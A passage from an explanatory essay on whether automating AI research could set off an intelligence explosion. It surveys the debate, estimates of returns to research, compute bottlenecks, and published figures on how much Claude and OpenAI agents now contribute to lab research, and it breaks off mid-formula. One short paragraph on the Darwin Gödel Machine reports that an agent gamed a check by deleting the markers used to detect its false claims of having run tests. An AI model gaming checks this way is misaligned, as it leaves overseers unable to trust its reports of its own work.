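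Yudkowsky replies that culture isn't separate from intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human families were surrounded by human culture, and none learned algebra. He then examines the strongest version of the opposing view, that learning to share knowledge was a one-time gain. Once a species can talk and write, it can't get the same benefit again, so a smarter machine might not be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees.

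He answers that people may have barely begun to share what they know. Speech is slow, and a student needs years to learn what a professor knows. If machines could copy complete skills from one to another, they might gain as much again as people gained from language. But he admits that the first 1 per cent of the ability to share knowledge could be worth more than the other 99. A thousand people who can talk may well outdo a hundred million who can't, but it doesn't follow that a thousand telepaths would outdo a hundred million people who can talk. He concludes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

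They also disagree about how useful the past is as a guide. In *Surprised by Brains*, one of his posts from the debate, Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic at the time of the first humans. The sceptic points out that natural selection is the only known source of complex designs, that it takes millions of years, and that brains have so far produced nothing better than hand axes. From these correct observations, the sceptic wrongly concludes that brains will never amount to much. The story is a good warning against extrapolating from the past when a new process takes over, but it can't establish that AI is such a process, since someone with a useless invention could tell the same story.

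If the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's theory of human evolution is correct, both men are partly right. He argues that as our ancestors accumulated useful knowledge, such as how to make fire and prepare food, natural selection favored those who were better at learning from others. Their larger brains could hold more knowledge, which made being a good learner even more advantageous. On this theory, human history does contain a self-reinforcing loop, but it operated across whole populations, and the effects of brains and culture can't be neatly separated.

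The question of credit affects who would benefit from an AI explosion as well as how fast it would be. If human progress came mostly from better brains, a single project that found much better algorithms could leave everyone else behind. *How is this not a surface analogy?*, a comment on LessWrong, notes that early humans' improvements to the brain couldn't spread to chimpanzees because species don't exchange genes, while innovations among humans also spread by means other than genes. Hanson thinks AI companies would keep learning from one another, and AI would speed up the whole economy. The change could still be dramatic, since he has estimated that the world economy might come to double in between a month and a year.

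Today's AI systems don't fit either account very well. They learn from much of what people have written, so they already have most of the benefit of human culture that comes through text. But when a model gains a new skill in training, its developer can copy the weights and run a million systems with exactly that skill the same day, whereas every human child has to learn to read from scratch.

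## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Since the early 1970s, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. They also found that research productivity was falling in farming, in medicine and in the US economy as a whole.

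Self-improvement could accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as long as r, the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. That estimate is probably too high, because chips also improved as factories gained experience. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate an r of 5 to 7 for computer hardware in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and acknowledge the same problem.

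The estimate of r is much lower for the whole economy than for chips. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity, which is roughly the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and equipment. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 per cent, so r was only about 0.27. Machines that took over AI research would speed up their own progress if r for AI were close to the figure for chips, but not if it were close to the figure for the whole economy.

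### The case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was several orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, since fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

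Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. He argues that AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the remaining problems are harder, whoever works on them. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

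But the research workforce would also compound. As long as r stays above 1, each round adds enough AI researchers to outweigh the increase in difficulty. Thorstad's argument therefore works only if returns are low from the start or fall along the way.

Returns to self-improvement must diminish eventually, because any fixed amount of hardware has a limit to what it can do. Eth and Davidson accept this but see no reason for the limit to be just above the human level. They estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶ FLOP without producing a system that could do everything a person can. This suggests training could become at least a hundred times more efficient. But the comparison leaves out evolution, which had already shaped the brain before any individual started learning.

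Thorstad also worries about bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity are hard to speed up a thousandfold. Software research can avoid these bottlenecks for a while, though. And as Ord argued, even a fixed speed-up could be dangerous.

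His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and predictions of protein structure. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. How large the improvement looks depends heavily on the scale used to measure it, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows. The objection is still a fair challenge to anyone who treats computing power and intelligence as interchangeable.

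### Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad thinks the two leading philosophical defences of the intelligence explosion fail to answer these objections. He argues that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries still lay ahead, so it can't show that returns would stay high for many generations. The comparison also doesn't separate intelligence from skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

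His criticism of Bostrom concerns recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement. Bostrom supposed that a roughly constant effort had been doubling the capacity of computers every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the one before, so recalcitrance must have been halving each time. Once a machine supplies the effort itself, effort also doubles whenever capacity does, so the speed of improvement quadruples (p = 2 in the growth equation). In Bostrom's model, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

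Thorstad answers that chip research effort grew eighteenfold rather than staying constant, and that intelligence didn't grow in step with hardware. The growth in effort matters less than he suggests. With a doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a unit of research still added well over 100,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Allowing for the extra effort reduces p from 2 to about 1.8, and growth is still explosive at that value.

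The second correction weakens Bostrom's argument far more than the first. If intelligence rises by one step each time the transistor count doubles, then each step in 2014 was the same size as in 1971 but took eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance rose. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on which scale is used to measure intelligence, and neither writer has a way to settle which scale is right.

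### Science already improves its own tools

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is already a recursively self-improving system. Scientists build computers and instruments, which help them do more science and build better instruments. Yet in his judgment, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and their computers have improved much faster than that.

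Chollet gave several reasons to expect diminishing returns. The founders of a field make its most important discoveries, so nobody will again have as much influence on information theory as Claude Shannon had in 1948. Larger fields are harder to coordinate, and newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. When one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

One weakness is that nobody has a unit for measuring progress in physics, so the claim that it has been steady is a matter of opinion. Another is that science has improved almost everything except the scientists' brains, a point Yudkowsky also made about Engelbart's team. Raising and training a scientist takes more than twenty years, however good the tools are. AI systems doing research could double in number as soon as someone halved the compute needed to run each one, so their improvements would feed back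 into research much faster.

Over a longer period, the feedback loop in science and technology did produce acceleration. Living standards rose very little for thousands of years before about 1800 and have since risen many times over. But income per person in the United States has grown by around 2 per cent a year for well over a century, even though the number of researchers has increased greatly. Chollet's example is therefore good evidence that such a loop can exist for a long time without causing an explosion, but it can't show how strong the loop would be if machines replaced the researchers.

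### Estimating the returns to software research

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort, as in the figures for chips and for the US economy. This works only if both have settled into steady growth. If ten people work on a new problem for ten years and keep making progress, their effort hasn't grown, so the division gives an infinite r, even though they may only have been using up the easy ideas.

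Erdil and colleagues found a large error of this kind in Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. They measured progress by how much less computing Stockfish needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests the developers' computers completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4.

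They then fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements made between 2013 and 2024. They added random jumps to the equation because progress is sometimes sudden, as when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020. The best-fitting values of λ and β were 0.39 and 0.48, which give an r of about 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so values of r from roughly 0.5 to 1.1 are plausible. Returns had appeared to be clearly accelerating under the earlier method, but under this better one they are probably slowing.

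Applied to Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, the same method gives an r of about 0.25, but Erdil and colleagues couldn't establish that the measured research effort had affected productivity at all. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that nearly seventy years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. Anyone who already believes that this kind of research drives productivity can still use the estimate, but the data give little reason to believe it.

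For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each. They started from a wide range of plausible values for λ and β and narrowed it using that rate and the number of people publishing papers on the subject. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates:

| Software | Efficiency doubled every | r |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.4 |
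| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 11 months | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 2 years | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 |

Fast progress doesn't imply a high r. Image recognition improved much faster than satisfiability solvers did, partly because many new researchers entered the field. The highest estimate is also one of the least reliable. Its two-year doubling time is based on the assumption that hardware doubles every two years and a one-sentence claim in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

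Eth and Davidson estimate that r for AI software is perhaps 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They start mainly from image recognition, where the 90 per cent range is 0.8 to 2.4. They think r could be up to twice as high after counting improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds, and perhaps twice as high again after counting new abilities that efficiency figures miss. These adjustments are justified only if the researchers already included in the estimate also produced those gains. If other people produced them, the calculation should include their work too, and r would rise by less.

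Ho and Whitfill (2025) are more cautious in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their ranges for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models all include values below and above 1, and they consider the underlying measures of effort and progress very imperfect.

Progress could still be very fast for a while if r were slightly below 1. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.9, but there are so many AI researchers at first that software doubles in three days. Each later doubling takes about 8 per cent longer than the one before, so software would double about 30 times in the first year. At the pace they give for 2025, about six doublings a year, that would take five years. The second year would bring only about a year and a half of progress at the 2025 pace.

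### When thinking needs experiments

All the historical estimates of r come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. If the added computing power produced some of the progress, extra thinking on a fixed number of chips would achieve less than those estimates suggest.

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training networks. If a company has enough chips for a hundred experiments a week, multiplying its researchers by a hundred would give it far more ideas than it could test. The extra researchers could still help by choosing better experiments, but how much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a company minimising its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1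 and complements if it is below 1.

A standard formula for combining the two, with equal weight on each, is

research effort = (½ × computeˢ + ½ × thinkingˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of compute × thinking. If compute stays fixed and thinking increases, research effort increases as follows:

| Thinking | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
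|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times as much | just under 2 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

With σ at 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would at most double the effort. Effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but that ceiling can be very high. At σ = 0.9, effort could rise up to 512-fold.

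Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for acceleration depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher, and with equal weights it must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort hits its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

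Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, σ is 1 if companies respond by using ten times as much compute per researcher, and 2 if they use a hundred times as much. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

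They then tried a second version, because a test on a small model may not show what works in the largest ones. Here the input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best model:

near-frontier experiments = research compute ÷ compute used to train the best model

This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

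The two versions disagree because the input in the first, a calculation, got cheaper, while the input in the second, a near-frontier experiment, got more expensive. If a calculation costs a tenth as much as before but an experiment needs a thousand times as many calculations, the experiment costs a hundred times as much. In both versions, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on computing. Companies do this when an input gets cheaper and can substitute for others, as in the first version, but when the input gets more expensive, as in the second, the growing share suggests that they couldn't do without it.

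Neither estimate is strong evidence. Both rely on only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into final training runs, almost the reverse of the ratio they used. A different constant ratio wouldn't change their results, but nobody knows whether the ratio was constant.

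The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold.

Eth and Davidson don't expect compute to stop progress soon. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so researchers can learn a lot about large models from small experiments. AI researchers could also find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and concentrate on scaffolds and other work that needs few large experiments. As algorithms become more efficient, each experiment also needs less compute.

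The last of these replies works only if small experiments remain informative. When efficiency doubles, an experiment of a given size needs half as much compute, but the company can also train a model that is effectively twice as large. It can then run no more near-frontier experiments than before. So which version of Whitfill and Wu's model is more realistic depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small models. Companies could test this directly by giving some teams more compute and others more staff.

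### Improvements that work only at large scale

Algorithmic efficiency may itself depend on compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important training methods from the preceding decade on small models. The methods accounted for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, while an earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the Gundlach team's estimate that efficiency in the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales.

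Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and compute) × compute

Suppose a company has compute of 10 and algorithm quality of 5, which give a capability of 50. Raising algorithm quality to 10 doubles capability to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more compute. If real algorithms are anything like this, AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips would run out of useful improvements much sooner than past progress suggests.

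Cunningham and colleagues also discuss an alternative explanation. Companies expected their compute to grow every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If their compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. We can't tell from this history how many such methods exist, because the leading companies have rarely needed them.

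### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these estimates to ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more human researchers or more compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They express this loop as a product of three numbers:

return to research × growth in research effort per unit of capability × growth in capability per unit of efficiency

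The loop is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by putting results from many tests on one scale. One ECI point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. The return to research is r. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, so r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
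2. Doubling the compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to its ECI score, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.
3. The remaining number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. In other words, each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

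When r is 1, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, or the growth rate will fall. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so if each point increases research effort by about 15 per cent, the effort roughly doubles.

They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Anthropic's engineers reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that may not have helped engineers at all. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent a point. At that rate, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 47 per cent, so progress would slow unless people or compute made up the difference.

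Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and engineers' work is only part of AI research. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as in one estimate for training large models, and σ is 1, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point.

But an average over 16 points may not show a recent increase. If all the gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

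The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. One estimate they cite is tenfold a year, instead of threefold, when all kinds of software improvement are counted. If research effort still triples each year, r becomes 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. With Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year recently, as companies have run many more AI agents. That would reduce r and raise the threshold.

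Cunningham and colleagues consider the gain in research effort the hardest of the three numbers to measure, and they say they have almost no direct evidence for it. The engineers were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. A survey about finishing engineering tasks also doesn't measure how much faster a company discovers better algorithms. The figure of 6.5 is better supported, but it depends on efficiency helping as much as compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict.

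The gains could also fall as companies use more AI. Researchers at METR, including Tom Cunningham, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after they spent a few thousand dollars in a run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The result covers one narrow task, but it is direct evidence that diminishing returns can affect AI researchers more than human ones.

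### Revenue that buys compute

A company whose AI improves can usually sell more of it and buy more chips with the money. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analysed such feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper that the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues apply the paper's general result to AI companies. When several loops operate at once, their strengths add up, so together they can sustain acceleration even if none could do so alone.

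Suppose each extra ECI point raises an AI company's revenue by 5 per cent and the company spends the money on computing. That percentage is only for illustration, since nobody has measured it well. If two thirds of research spending goes on compute and the other values stay as before, the loops have these strengths:

| Loop | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI does more research | 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 | 0.56 |
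| Revenue buys compute for training | 0.05 × 6.5 | 0.33 |
| Revenue buys compute for research | 1 × ⅔ × 0.05 × 6.5 | 0.22 |

The total is about 1.1, so progress would accelerate, although the research loop alone falls well short. (The 0.087 is the 9 per cent gain as a natural logarithm.) Extra compute would also ease the bottlenecks by letting the company run more experiments and use algorithms that work only at large scale. AI products can add another loop by bringing in useful data.

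These loops are slower than one that runs through software alone. A company can start using a better algorithm within days, but a new data centre takes a year or more to build and needs chips and electricity that its competitors also want. If AI companies all increase their orders at once, prices rise and the same revenue buys less compute. Local opposition can also delay construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

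For now, AI companies pay for much of their computing with investors' money. This lets them buy chips long before the revenue arrives, which speeds up the loop as long as investors expect large profits. But investors can stop funding them for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

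## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Turing imagined an experimenter who improves a machine by thinking of fixes instead of waiting for random mutations. AI systems can now improve parts of their own machinery in a similar way. The companies that build them have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

### Systems that improve parts of themselves

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, combines evolutionary selection with changes proposed by a language model:

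1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database and shows it to a Gemini language model, along with other versions that did well and their scores.
3. The language model proposes edits to the code.
4. The scoring program runs the edited version, and AlphaEvolve stores it with its score. Versions with better scores are more likely to become the starting point for later edits.

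The database also keeps some weaker versions that differ from the best ones, which makes the search less likely to get stuck at a local optimum. A random change to a program usually breaks it, but Gemini has learned from an enormous amount of code, so its edits are much more likely to help.

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains Gemini. One target was a kernel, a small program that divides large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve's version ran 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The overall saving was much smaller because the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also improved the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which frees an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

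This creates a feedback loop, because a better Gemini can propose better edits, but a 1 per cent saving in training time makes the loop very weak. It would take about 69 such savings to halve the training time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, AI researchers already find the equivalent of a 1 per cent saving every three or four days. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that each pass through the loop takes months. The saving in labour may matter more, since AlphaEvolve did in days work that had taken engineers months.

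The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues also described in May 2025, rewrites the program that does the rewriting. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, an older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never practical, so the newer system tries each change and tests the result:

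1. It starts with one coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold that lets the model run commands and edit files.
2. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
3. A language model reads the records of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code.
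4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second test that covered several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The gains were smaller when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, so agents that were better at programming also seem to have been better at improving agents.

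The system could not change the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tests, or the procedure for choosing which agent to modify. All its gains came from the scaffold, the software around the model, where Ord expects improvements to run out soon. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released the same month, scored about 73 per cent on SWE-bench with a simple scaffold, so 80 rounds of rewriting the scaffold around an old model achieved less than training a better one.

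Automatic scoring can also reward cheating. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

### What the laboratories count

AI companies have published much larger figures for their own work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. It also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

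Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model, without changing what the program does. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The exercise allows fair comparisons between models and with people, but Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a real speed-up in training. The result depends on how inefficient the program was to start with, and engineers have already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the software that trains large models. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain is a better guide to how much that software can still be improved.

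In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

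IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so Anthropic's own product judged how much of the work it had led.

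The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent is also partly a result of counting tasks that pass a threshold. If Claude could do just under "most" of many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all into the leading category at about the same time. The index shows that people are giving up detailed control of a growing share of the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

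OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at customer prices.

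An agent-workday measures running time, so eight hours spent on a useless idea count as much as eight hours spent fixing a serious bug. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

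Outsiders have had little evidence to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### Giving AI a whole research problem

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can run a project from beginning to end. The project was to study whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters if people are ever to supervise machines more capable than themselves. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's test score and the score the strong model would get after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while a team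 of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000. If the two scores were 60 and 80, for example, the strong model would score 64.6 with the humans' result and 79.4 with Claude's.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, which neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine was built to do. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Many important research questions have no scoring rule, or have one only after someone has done the hard part.

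To test research judgment, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent. Because Anthropic had picked moments when people had chosen badly, it repeated the test on 127 moments when they had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The higher score for Mythos Preview in the first test is good evidence that the models are improving, but the low scores in the second suggest that Claude still can't replace a researcher who is on the right track.

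*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. The system's paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

Anthropic says Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

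### Code, tasks and the pace of progress

The amount of code AI writes, the number of tasks it completes and the pace of AI progress are different quantities. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researcher spends four weeks writing code, two weeks deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and four weeks waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes half a week and the project takes six and a half weeks, so the project as a whole is only about one and a half times as fast.

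More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Some of the extra work is useful but would not have been done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error in Anthropic's systems, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the task for that long, so Claude did not save four years of labour.

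Finishing more tasks speeds up progress only if those tasks were holding it back. Anthropic has found that people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, so review has become a new bottleneck. A shortage of chips can be another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, then its unreleased flagship, for security reasons. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 per cent over the following week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers evidently had many other experiments waiting for chips. Agents that propose more experiments would lengthen that queue, unless they also choose better ones.

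People are also unreliable judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to be careful with the survey in which Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

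Even a true fourfold gain might not double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the gain it was observing, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this is far too high and guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. The two disagree about how much progress depends on labour. Under the formula for combining labour and compute with σ = 1, a fourfold gain in labour would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

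Both results are compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report released with the model in September 2026. It records no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, the writer Ramez Naam judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat. OpenAI did report rising success on the tasks its researchers delegate to agents, but the researchers choose those tasks and help the agents finish them. OpenAI also cautions that the overall pace of progress probably lags behind its figures for agents.

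Even a clear rise in pace wouldn't prove that improvements were compounding. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemics, which grow if each infected person infects more than one other. His version for AI is

reproduction number = share of the gain that gets through × gain in research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty

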